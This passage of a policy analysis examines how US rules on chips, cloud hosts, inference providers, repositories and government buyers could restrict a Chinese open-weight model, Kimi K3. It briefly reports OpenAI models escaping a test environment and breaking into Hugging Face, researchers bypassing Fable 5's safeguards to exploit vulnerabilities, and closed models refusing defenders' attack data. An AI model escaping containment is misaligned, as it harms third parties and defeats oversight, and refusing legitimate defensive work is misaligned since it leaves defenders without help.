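INF Tech's 2,300 chips, at about 40,000 TPP each, total about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold. Running K3 takes much less. Two servers with eight H200s each have enough memory for it and total about 253,000 TPP, or 2% of the threshold. One data centre could run more than 40 such copies before reaching the threshold, and each copy can serve many people at once. Running a model as small as Mage-Flow takes less than a thousandth of the threshold.

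The threshold is therefore suited to slowing Chinese AI companies, which need many chips to train models and serve millions of customers. The bureau did not choose it to stop individual misuse, and it is not suited to that.

A customer can also evade a volume threshold by dividing its work among hosts, which is easier when running a model than when training one. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that an operator has networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider whether to keep computing power for customers from the listed countries separate from the rest. A Chinese company could rent 150 GB300s from each of ten unconnected hosts. This would hamper the training of a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it would make little difference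 to running one, since each copy works on its own.

### Identity checks for every customer

Commerce had proposed quite different duties in January 2024. American cloud hosts, and foreign firms that resell their services, would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including those on free trials, and record their names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the internet addresses they logged in from. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, and Commerce could have ordered them to restrict accounts from particular countries or people.

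This know-your-customer proposal set no minimum for the identity check, so it would have covered a foreign fraudster who rented a single server. It was also more intrusive, because a host would have had to check every customer to find out which were foreign. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order that was the basis for the reports about training, but the identity checks were based on an order he had signed in January 2021. Commerce had still not finalized the checks in 2025, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 does not include them.

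In some respects, American hosts have lighter duties than hosts in Malaysia. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Moving a chip from a warehouse in Texas to a data centre in Ohio is not an export, so export controls do not apply.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the Republican congressman Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, could help close that gap by extending export controls from the movement of chips to remote access. The bill has passed the House, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but had not passed the Senate as of early December 2026. Congress and the administration have not always pursued the same policy. In January 2026, just as members of Congress were becoming more interested in restricting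 remote access, the administration reopened a way for Nvidia to sell H200s directly to China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Such sales give Chinese companies less reason to rent the chips.

If it became law, the Act would give Commerce a firmer legal basis for asking who is using a host's computers remotely, but it would not by itself let the host recognise K3.

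### Privacy and confidential computing

Many companies rent servers for medical records, trade secrets or unpublished research. A host that inspected their work would expose it to its own staff and to anyone who broke into its systems. Heim and his co-authors would largely rely on billing information, which avoids this problem. That information is enough for a threshold on training and works reasonably well for the November rule, because the contract gives the customer's name and the number of chips, but it cannot support a ban on K3.

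A host could ask every business customer to declare which models it runs, without checking the answers. Fraudsters would lie, but most honest companies would stop using K3 if the contract forbade it. Declarations might therefore be enough for a government worried about economic dependence.

Hosts are also losing the ability to inspect their customers' workloads. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips support confidential computing, which uses encryption and hardware barriers to stop even the host's engineers from reading a customer's data while the chip is processing it. A duty to inspect workloads can achieve less as more customers turn this feature on.

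But confidential computing could also make checking easier. A protected machine can produce a signed statement of the software it has loaded, which a customer could use to prove that the machine runs an approved model without revealing anyone's prompts. This would suit a government agency or a bank that wanted to show it had removed K3. To catch customers who hide K3, however, hosts would have to demand this proof from every customer and refuse those who could not give it. The list of approved software would then have to include all the ordinary programs that customers run on rented machines, and someone would have to update it every day.

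### Small and foreign hosts

If Amazon and Microsoft turn customers away, smaller or foreign hosts may take them. The November rule applies to foreign hosts through their chips, since nearly all of these hosts want hardware that depends on American technology. The rule still covers an American chip when it is built into a foreign-made server. The bureau has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

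Nvidia has become an enforcer. Early in November 2026, it reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). After the rule came out, it warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). Nvidia is a supplier, whereas most of Van Loo's enforcer-firms are customers, but a host that cannot get comparable chips elsewhere is just as dependent on it.

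The early effects were large. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and that banks suspended loans for related projects. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips. Some customers who did not get their servers presumably had no Chinese tenants. If so, this is the kind of over-blocking Hamdani predicted, and it began before the government had much time to refuse licences.

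The threat of future export restrictions is weaker against a host that already has the chips it needs, unless the government also goes after its other suppliers or its bank. It is weaker still against hosts that use smuggled chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, which would be several hundred thousand chips or more. Part of their evidence is that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. They concede that trade figures often disagree and that this category includes ordinary servers. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of about $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is hard to explain without AI chips.

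Small hosts fall outside the main licence requirement, because a host with fewer than 200 GB300s and no links to other sites cannot reach the threshold even if every customer is Chinese. This spares small firms much paperwork and barely weakens the rule, since a Chinese technology giant would have to rent from dozens of them. But a fraudster needs only one small host, so a government that wanted to stop fraudsters would have to include even the smallest hosts, which can least afford to check customers.

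### Misuse that needs little computing power

Suppose a scammer rents sixteen H200s (two servers) for an evening and has K3 write scam emails. The host sees a small, ordinary order. The government would have to lower the threshold by about 98% to catch him by volume, and hosts would then have to examine every start-up and university laboratory that rents two servers. If he switched to a smaller model, he would need only one chip, and no threshold would be useful.

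Larger-scale misuse, such as running hundreds of copies of K3 around the clock to search for weaknesses in other people's computers, would need thousands of H200s. A host would notice an order that size, even if it could not tell what it was for. But a group with that much money can also rent the machines through a company that looks like a respectable software business, or buy its own.

An identity check without a threshold, as in the 2024 proposal, does more against small-scale misuse. It makes anonymous accounts harder to get and gives investigators a name to start from, though the host can't use it to predict which customers will commit fraud. People with little skill or patience may give up. Others will use a stolen identity, and the host will probably first hear about them from a victim, a bank or the police. By then it can only close the account and hand over its records.

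## Duties on inference providers and model repositories

Inference providers have more direct control than any other intermediary over how people use open-weight models. A provider such as Together AI knows which model a customer is using because it loaded the model itself, whereas a cloud host usually finds out only if the customer says so. The provider's customers choose a model from a list and pay for the text they send and receive. If a law required Together AI to stop offering Kimi K3, the company could do most of this in a day, with little need to question its customers or search their files.

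### How a provider withdraws a model

The provider first has to find everywhere it runs K3. Besides selling K3 under its own name, it may sell a compressed version under another name, run fine-tuned copies that customers uploaded, or offer a service that picks a model for each request and sometimes picks K3. If the order names only "Kimi K3", the provider's lawyers have to decide which of these the order covers.

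The provider then takes K3 off its list, and requests for the model return an error message. It unloads the weights and uses the machines for other models. This takes minutes, or a few hours if the provider lets running jobs finish. It may also have to delete its stored copies and refund customers who had reserved machines for K3 months ahead.

Customers have more work to do, because software that sends every request to K3 stops working until somebody changes it. But many providers accept requests in the same format, so a programmer who wants to keep K3 often only has to enter another provider's address and access key. Changing to a different model takes longer, because the company has to adjust its prompts and test the results again. If a single provider drops K3, many of its customers will probably switch providers to keep it. They have much more reason to change models if every large provider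 drops K3 on the same day.

Governments often announce such rules in advance, which gives customers time to copy the weights. K3's files come to about 1.56 terabytes, or 12.48 trillion bits. Over an office connection of one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, the download takes

12,480 billion ÷ 1 billion = 12,480 seconds,

or about three and a half hours. Anyone with a copy can run it on two rented servers with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips each, so even a small firm could set itself up as a new provider. It would find customers easily, since each provider that drops K3 leaves more business for those that still offer it.

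Foreign providers can also take over these customers. The United States can pressure many of these providers by threatening their supply of Nvidia chips, but this works less well for K3 because they can serve it on Chinese chips instead. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source*, reports that Alibaba had K3 running on its own chips by the time the weights came out, and that a system built on Huawei's chips could also run it.

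### How many providers there are

Bresnick counted 16 providers outside China for DeepSeek's latest model, including the American companies Together AI, Baseten, Fireworks and Amazon. A government could easily contact all 16.

The count of 16 providers does not show how use is divided among them. A duty on the three largest would cover 75% of this hosted use if each had a quarter of the customers, but 19% if all 16 were the same size. A government would need each provider's traffic figures to know which case is closer to the truth, and a reporting duty could supply them. The providers may also depend on fewer companies than their number suggests, because many rent machines from the same cloud hosts.

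Download counts are an even poorer guide to use, because one company may fetch a model's files every time it starts a server, while an inference provider may download them once and serve a million people. The three million monthly downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b therefore do not show how many people use it.

### The proposal to make hosts liable for Chinese models

Moonshot opened K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. In between, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration wanted to restrict Chinese models. It listed four measures that officials had considered:

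- The Commerce Department would add several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office would publish an advisory that would in practice discourage companies from using Chinese models.
- An executive order would let US companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
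- Commerce would use its powers over supply chains against Chinese open-weight models.

All four date from 2025, so none was a response to K3. Officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation had blocked them all. In July 2026, Axios reported that support for a ban was growing again, partly because some of those officials had left. Its report relied on unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department answered its questions.

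Axios describes the hosting order in one sentence and doesn't explain what counts as a breach. The term could cover K3 leaking a customer's data through a hidden weakness, or a customer using K3 to break into someone else's network. The first reading fits the words better, and under it the order would protect the provider's customers but do little to prevent misuse.

No provider can honestly guarantee the security of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, because researchers have no reliable way to rule out hidden behaviour. The order would therefore amount to strict liability, and providers would have little reason to accept it. Suppose a provider earns $3 million a year from K3 but could keep $2.5 million of that by moving customers to another model on its list. Offering K3 is then worth only $500,000 a year. A 1% yearly chance of paying $100 million costs $1 million a year on average, so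 the provider would drop K3.

Unlike a cloud host that turns risky customers away, the provider drops a product and keeps most of its customers. The order would do less damage to lawful users than strict liability on hosts, but it would work almost like a ban on Chinese models among providers with enough money to fear a lawsuit. Providers would face no such liability for an American model with the same weakness. It is unclear whether courts would allow an executive order to impose this liability.

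### What the government has done since July

As of late November 2026, the administration had not adopted the hosting order. In August it settled on a framework under which developers can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework states it should not be read as restricting open models after their release.

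The advisory may be the measure that came closest to happening. The NSA and two other agencies issued it jointly in September 2026, and two House committees used it in their investigation of Chinese models. In November, Treasury and White House officials discussed requiring companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support, according to a Reuters story, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The November remote-access rule restricts chips and leaves American providers free to offer K3.

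Zhou found that, by mid-October, Commerce had not added any developer to the Entity List over distillation. A listing would probably have achieved little, because the list mainly controls what Americans send to a company, as ComplexDiscovery points out. Axios says a listing would effectively cut off American access to the developers without a licence, but Zhipu's case supports ComplexDiscovery. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.AI, is on the Entity List, yet it published the leading open-weight model of June 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use it.

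Sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July, could forbid Americans from doing business with a developer. They would probably affect Moonshot's K3 more than Zhipu's model, because Moonshot requires high-revenue resellers to sign a separate agreement, which American providers could not easily do under sanctions. Small providers, and companies that run K3 for themselves, do not need this agreement.

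### The dispute over restricting open weights

On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions. Microsoft also posted it. The letter started with 25 signatories and had more than 270 by 3 August. The signatories include Together AI, Baseten, Fireworks, Hugging Face and Amazon, which would have to carry out any duty on providers and repositories. Google and OpenAI also signed, although they sell closed models.

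The letter argues that open weights make AI cheaper, let customers control their own data, and keep a few developers from dominating the market. It acknowledges that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but says defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to address unlawful copying of closed models through narrower laws.

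The letter never mentions China, so someone could sign it and still support a duty that covers only Chinese models. In practice, open models and Chinese models are hard to separate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. Two days before the letter, nearly 200 start-ups explicitly asked the administration not to ban American access to Chinese models because a ban would raise their costs.

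Supporters of restrictions worry about dependence and misuse. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, argues that Chinese developers sell below cost with state support and that customers will find it expensive to leave later. It also warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The report cites an American developer's finding that the model builds cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. That developer competes with Zhipu, but the US standards agency also rated the model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

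The evidence against K3 was weaker. British and American government institutes tested it within a week of its launch and found that its cyber capabilities were well below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). A government that restricted K3 in July to prevent cyberattacks would have been acting mostly on suspicion.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered the letter on 27 July. He opposed a ban on open weights but wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He doubted that openness reliably helps defenders. His main example was biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a dangerous virus, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds his concerns about cybersecurity credible but expects that restrictions would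 favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

Amodei's proposal would still need intermediaries. Moonshot can ignore an American testing rule, so the United States would have to forbid providers from offering untested models. This seems better than requiring them to guarantee security, because a provider can check whether a model is on a list of tested models. The institutes also would not need Moonshot's cooperation, since they can test any model they can download.

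### Recognising a renamed or modified model

A provider required to drop Moonshot's K3 could fine-tune it and call the result "Atlas Pro" without ever mentioning Moonshot. The House committees say such copies end up in other products with no sign of where they came from.

A repository has the files and can compare them with the original in several ways. Each works against some changes and fails against others:

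| What someone did to K3 | Same digital fingerprint | Same structure | Similar weights | Similar answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuned it | No | Usually | Usually | Often |
| Compressed it | No | Often | Usually | Usually |
| Merged it with another model | No | Usually | Partly | Partly |
| Distilled it into a new model | No | Usually not | No | Perhaps |

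To compare weights, a checker treats all the numbers in each model as one long list and calculates how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The score is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for models that two companies trained separately. Suppose fine-tuning adds a change 5% as large as the original weights, in an unrelated direction. The score is then

1 ÷ √(1 + 0.05²) ≈ 0.999,

so the derivative is easy to recognise. Someone who wants to hide it can reorder the model's internal units. This leaves the answers unchanged but spoils the comparison until the checker works out the new order.

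Distillation is much harder to prove, because the new model shares no weights with the old one. Most of the evidence is in the models' answers, which may be similar because both models learned from the same public text. In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot had already denied distillation, and several researchers doubted there had been enough time for it. ComplexDiscovery expects any legal case to depend on access logs, payment records and training data, none of which a repository has.

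The Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill would nevertheless cover distillation. Zhou explains that it would stop the Defense Department from using listed Chinese models and anything "substantially derived" from them, whether by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. This would close the most obvious loophole, but someone would have to decide how much copying is substantial. If the White House is right about K3, K3 would count as a derivative of an American model under the same test.

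A repository also has to check many models that don't derive from K3. Suppose people upload 100,000 models in a month and 500 of them derive from K3. A checking program that catches 90% of the derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of the other models would flag 450 derivatives and 995 unrelated models. The repository must then either pay people to examine all 1,445 or delete them all, and strict liability would encourage it to delete them.

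Inference providers have fewer models to check, since they choose most of what they offer. A provider that has agreed to drop K3 can ask its suppliers where a model came from and compare the model's files with K3's. If the provider itself is hiding K3, a regulator has to inspect its machines or question its staff, because customers see only the model's answers.

### How providers and repositories enforce their own rules

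Many providers already refuse some customers and requests without being legally required to. To combat distillation, for example, Anthropic built a system to detect customers who were collecting its models' answers in bulk, cut their quotas, and banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to Zhou. Anthropic says it reduced the reasoning text that customers could extract by 90 to 99%, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. It also asked other providers and cloud platforms to do the same, because otherwise the copying would move to less protected services.

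Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to act, since distillation helps its competitors. A provider of K3 gains much less by catching a customer who defrauds strangers. It could install similar filters, but they cost money and annoy customers, who can get the same model without filters from another provider.

Filters can also block the people they are supposed to protect. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack data, leading American closed models refused to process it because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. ComplexDiscovery reports that Hugging Face used an open Chinese model instead. If every provider had to filter cyber requests strictly, a company in this position would need its own copy of a model.

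Repositories have less experience with systematic enforcement. Hugging Face's staff hesitated over even one well-known model, GPT-4chan, and when Civitai banned models of real people, thousands of those models appeared on Hugging Face. Each site can remove the models it finds, but neither can make the other adopt its rules. A legal duty could apply to both, though it would not reach repositories abroad, such as Alibaba's ModelScope in China.

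Blocking K3 on a repository also does nothing about the copies people have already downloaded. A duty on repositories is therefore most useful before a release or in the first few hours after it, but a government rarely knows by then that it wants to restrict the model. Later, removal mainly affects people who look for K3 in the usual place and give up when it isn't there.

### The forced withdrawal of Fable 5

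Closed models are much easier to withdraw than open ones. In response to an American government order of 12 June 2026, for example, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for customers in the United States and abroad. It received the order at 5:21 p.m. and cut off access the same day. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 four days later. Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, after 19 days. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait a little longer. Although those three companies are much larger than Anthropic, they could not keep running their own copy of the model, as a provider of K3 could.

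*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as the first case in which a government made a company withdraw a model from general use. That is true only of worldwide withdrawals, since OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after an order from the country's data-protection authority.

The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could write the same code, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and an older, smaller model of its own. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if the finding is right, the order took a product away from its users without removing the ability that worried the government.

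The order gave the government leverage. Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The company also agreed to report security risks and malicious use. Commerce can restore the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

If researchers had found the same flaw in K3, Moonshot could have added a filter to its own service. Every other inference provider would have had to add its own, and people who ran K3 on their own machines could have gone without one.

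## Duties on large enterprise buyers

Even if every American inference provider dropped Kimi K3, a large bank could still run the model in its own data centre. A duty on the bank would cover that use. The bank can find out which models it uses by asking its engineers and suppliers.

A government could forbid companies to use K3. The United States has so far preferred to start with its own purchases. Federal contracts totaled about $755 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.

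### How a rule on government purchases spreads

Suppose the Pentagon bans K3 from its computers. An aircraft manufacturer could still use K3 to write the manuals it delivers to the Pentagon, so the Pentagon adds a clause to the manufacturer's contract. The manufacturer buys translation software from a smaller firm and copies the clause into that contract. The smaller firm then asks the start-up that supplies its translation model what the model is based on. The start-up may never have dealt with the government, but it will lose a customer if the model is based on K3. The manufacturer and the software firm are enforcer-firms in Van Loo's sense, because they police suppliers that want their business.

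A supplier that uses K3 can remove it from everything it sells, or only from what it sells for government work. Two hypothetical software companies sell directly to the government. Each earns $2 million a year in profit from those sales and would have to spend $1 million a year to maintain a separate version without K3. Using K3 instead of an American model saves one company $3 million a year and the other $300,000.

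| Yearly cost of each choice | Heavy user of K3 | Light user of K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop K3 for all customers | $3 million | $300,000 |
| Maintain a separate government version | $1 million | $1 million |
| Give up government sales | $2 million | $2 million |

The company that uses K3 lightly drops it for all its customers, including those with no connection to the government, while the company that uses it heavily maintains one version with K3 and one without, and most of its customers keep K3.

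The government could go further and refuse to buy from any company that uses K3 anywhere in its business. A separate version would no longer help. The light user would still drop K3, but the heavy user would give up its government sales, because that costs less than giving up K3. If those sales brought in $5 million a year, the heavy user would drop K3 instead. A stricter rule therefore works well on companies that earn a lot from the government, but may drive away those that earn little from government sales and depend heavily on the model.

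### The exclusion of Huawei and ZTE

Congress has already used both kinds of rule against the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned in 2012 that their equipment threatened American networks. In August 2018 Congress passed Section 889 of the annual defence act. The law firm Freshfields considers it the most notable use of these acts to remove foreign technology from the defence supply chain.

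From August 2019, Section 889 barred federal agencies from buying the equipment. From August 2020, it also barred them from signing contracts with any company that used the equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even one unrelated to government work. Contractors had to make a "reasonable inquiry" by checking the information they already had, but did not need to hire an auditor. The ban on supplying the equipment also applied to subcontractors, while the ban on using it applied only to the company that signed with the government. Even so, the agencies that wrote the contracting rules expected compliance to cost more than $10 billion in the first year.

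The largest phone companies had mostly avoided Huawei, partly under government pressure. Small rural carriers kept buying its equipment because, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, it was affordable and it worked. Few of them had federal contracts worth protecting, so Congress eventually paid them to remove the equipment. Congress created a reimbursement programme in March 2020 and gave it $1.9 billion that December. By July 2022, the Federal Communications Commission, which ran the programme, had approved costs of $4.98 billion but could pay carriers only about 40 cents on the dollar. Congress provided the remaining $3.08 billion in December 2024, twelve years after the original warning.

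The federal ban also did not cover state and local governments. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in 2022 that at least 1,681 of them had bought equipment or services from the companies named in Section 889 between 2015 and 2021, though some of those purchases came before the ban.

The committee expects Chinese AI models to follow the same path, and to be harder to remove because renamed copies are difficult to trace. But once a company has found a model, replacing it should usually be much easier than replacing a radio, because it doesn't require sending workers up a tower.

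### What Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere run

The committee's evidence comes from a seven-month investigation with the House Select Committee on China, which ended in a joint report on 20 November 2026. The committees examined three American companies, beginning with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere in April and adding DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff.

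Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on American service providers' servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb says its AI work runs overwhelmingly on American models and it uses only a few Chinese ones.

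DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had put 25 Chinese model families to what it called "non-trivial" use, meaning each cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash estimated it would need up to six months to replace one model that was part of a larger system, but could switch almost immediately in most other cases.

Anysphere makes Cursor, a tool for writing software, and sells it with its own model, Composer 2. It built Composer 2 by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on code. The public learned this only after an outside developer recognised the underlying model, though Cursor's technical report does name it. Companies that paid for Composer 2 before then could have been using a Chinese model without knowing it. Anysphere told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese models because of geopolitical risk,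 but it has not decided to do so or set a timetable, according to Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has ever paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. Airbnb pays its American service providers, so its accounts show spending on computing, and Alibaba's show no income from Airbnb. The amounts can also be small, since DoorDash's 25 model families could all have passed its threshold for as little as $125,000 in total. A regulator who looked for payments to China would conclude that neither company used Chinese AI, and one who looked for large computing bills might miss a cheap model that an important system relies on.

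Running Qwen in the United States also weakens part of the case for removing it. The committees accept that running it there substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. New licence terms for later models would not affect the copies Airbnb already has. Airbnb would still depend on Alibaba for better versions of Qwen, and the committees point out that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If that happened, Airbnb could keep its assistant running while it looked for another model, which would leave it in a better position than a telephone company that can no longer get spare parts.

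Other risks remain even when the model runs on American servers. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that independent researchers found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. This matters more for a coding tool such as Composer 2 than for a tool that summarizes support calls.

The committees describe these three companies as illustrative, and three are too few to show how common such use is. The report does not appear to accuse any of them of breaking the law. It explains their choice of Chinese models by noting that the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed. A company that must give up Qwen may therefore have to accept a weaker model or pay more for a closed one. American developers are trying to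 close this gap. Reflection AI, for example, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026.

### Rules on Chinese models in government work

The United States already has one rule restricting buyers' use of Chinese AI. Section 1532 of the defence act for 2026 gave the Pentagon 30 days to start removing AI developed by DeepSeek or by companies tied to its parent, High Flyer. Contractors may not use this AI to perform a Pentagon contract, according to the copy of the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). They may still use it for other customers, whereas Section 889 bars contractors from using Huawei equipment even for other customers. The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban for research, security testing, military operations and critical functions.

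The secretary can also extend the ban to any AI company based in China whose products he considers a security risk. He could therefore exclude K3 from contract work without a new law. Contractors already have to investigate the origin and ownership of the models they use, according to Freshfields.

Section 1532 is less clear about derivatives. It covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek, including successor models. If an American company fine-tunes a DeepSeek model and sells it under a new name, a lawyer could argue that the American company developed it.

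Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would close this gap. It would order the Pentagon to stop buying, deploying or using models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Tencent, and models substantially derived from theirs. According to Zhou, whether a model is substantially derived depends on its weights, parameters and training outputs. Composer 2 would almost certainly be covered, because Anysphere started from Kimi's weights.

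The Senate Armed Services Committee sent the defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), to the full Senate on 15 June. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its own bill, while the Senate text was still the committee's version. The two chambers must agree on a single text before Section 1651 can become law, and they could narrow or drop the section.

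Other proposals would apply to the whole federal government. In May 2025, two senators introduced a bill to stop contractors from using DeepSeek on any federal contract. They argued that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to share the data it collects (Office of Senator Bill Cassidy, *Cassidy, Rosen Introduce Legislation to Protect Sensitive Federal Data from DeepSeek*, 2025). This argument is strong against using DeepSeek's own app but weak against running its weights on an American server, because DeepSeek collects no data there.

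Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced a broader bill, the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), on 1 October 2026. It would bar federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern" and require them to remove any already in their systems. Agencies also could not buy software that relies on such a model. An American company that built its payroll program on Qwen would have to replace Qwen or stop selling the program to the government. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write the rules, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The bill was still only a proposal when Zhou described it in mid-October.

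The House committees want to keep Chinese models out of high-risk operations in critical infrastructure, such as parts of the power grid. This duty would apply whether or not a company sells to the government. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, who expects companies and utilities to ignore security when a product is cheaper. If he is right, a utility with no federal contracts will keep using a cheaper Chinese model until a law forbids it.

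The committees also propose an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. Anysphere, for example, would declare Kimi K2.5 to its customers, who would pass the information on to theirs. The list would make every other buyer rule easier to follow, because a company cannot remove a model it does not know about. But it relies on each supplier's own disclosures, so a supplier that hides a Chinese model in its product could leave it off the list.

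The disclosure rule that officials discussed in November would be much milder. It would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Three people told Reuters that the plan was meant to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The plan may never become a formal rule.

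Disclosure would cost very little and would give the government figures it cannot get from company accounts. Its effect on use depends on whether anyone cares which models a company uses. A guest probably won't cancel an Airbnb booking because Qwen summarised their complaint, but a defence company might cancel its Cursor subscriptions over a model Cursor disclosed. The government would also have to define "use". At its own threshold of $5,000, DoorDash would have to disclose 25 model families. If every test by an engineer counted, almost every large technology company might have to post the same notice, and readers would learn little from it.

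### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon used a buyer rule against Anthropic, an American developer that had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Such a ban would have been even broader than Section 889 and applied to Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power.

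The formal notice in March was narrower. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said it covered Claude only where contractors used it directly in Pentagon contracts. Microsoft's lawyers reached a similar conclusion, and the company kept offering Claude to its other customers. Lockheed Martin, the largest American defence contractor, said it would follow the government's direction and expected little disruption because it did not depend on a single supplier of language models. Some small defence firms acted before the notice arrived. An investor at J2 Ventures told CNBC that ten companies the firm had funded had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it.

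Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's order to the agencies, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under another law. As a result, in April Anthropic was still shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies while the cases continued.

The contractors behaved much like the companies in the example above. Those with mostly military customers dropped Claude quickly, while Microsoft, which has a huge commercial business, separated its military customers from the rest. Anthropic's commercial sales evidently survived, since Fable 5 was a mass-market product by June. The episode is an imperfect guide to K3, however, because Claude was popular, many companies thought the designation unlawful, and the courts intervened within weeks. Fewer companies would risk continuing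 to use a Chinese model, especially if Congress had passed the ban.

### Companies and employees outside the rules

Duties on large buyers mainly affect ordinary commercial use, and they can do so before they become law. Zhou expects that defence contractors and companies in regulated industries may cut back on Chinese models even where those models are still legal. Anysphere may be an early example, since its new owner, SpaceX, is a major Pentagon contractor. However, the only reason Anysphere gave for cutting back was geopolitical risk.

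Procurement rules have much less effect on companies with few government customers. Airbnb and DoorDash, two of the three companies the committees chose to investigate, sell mainly to the public and could probably ignore a procurement ban at little cost. A disclosure rule or a direct ban would cover them.

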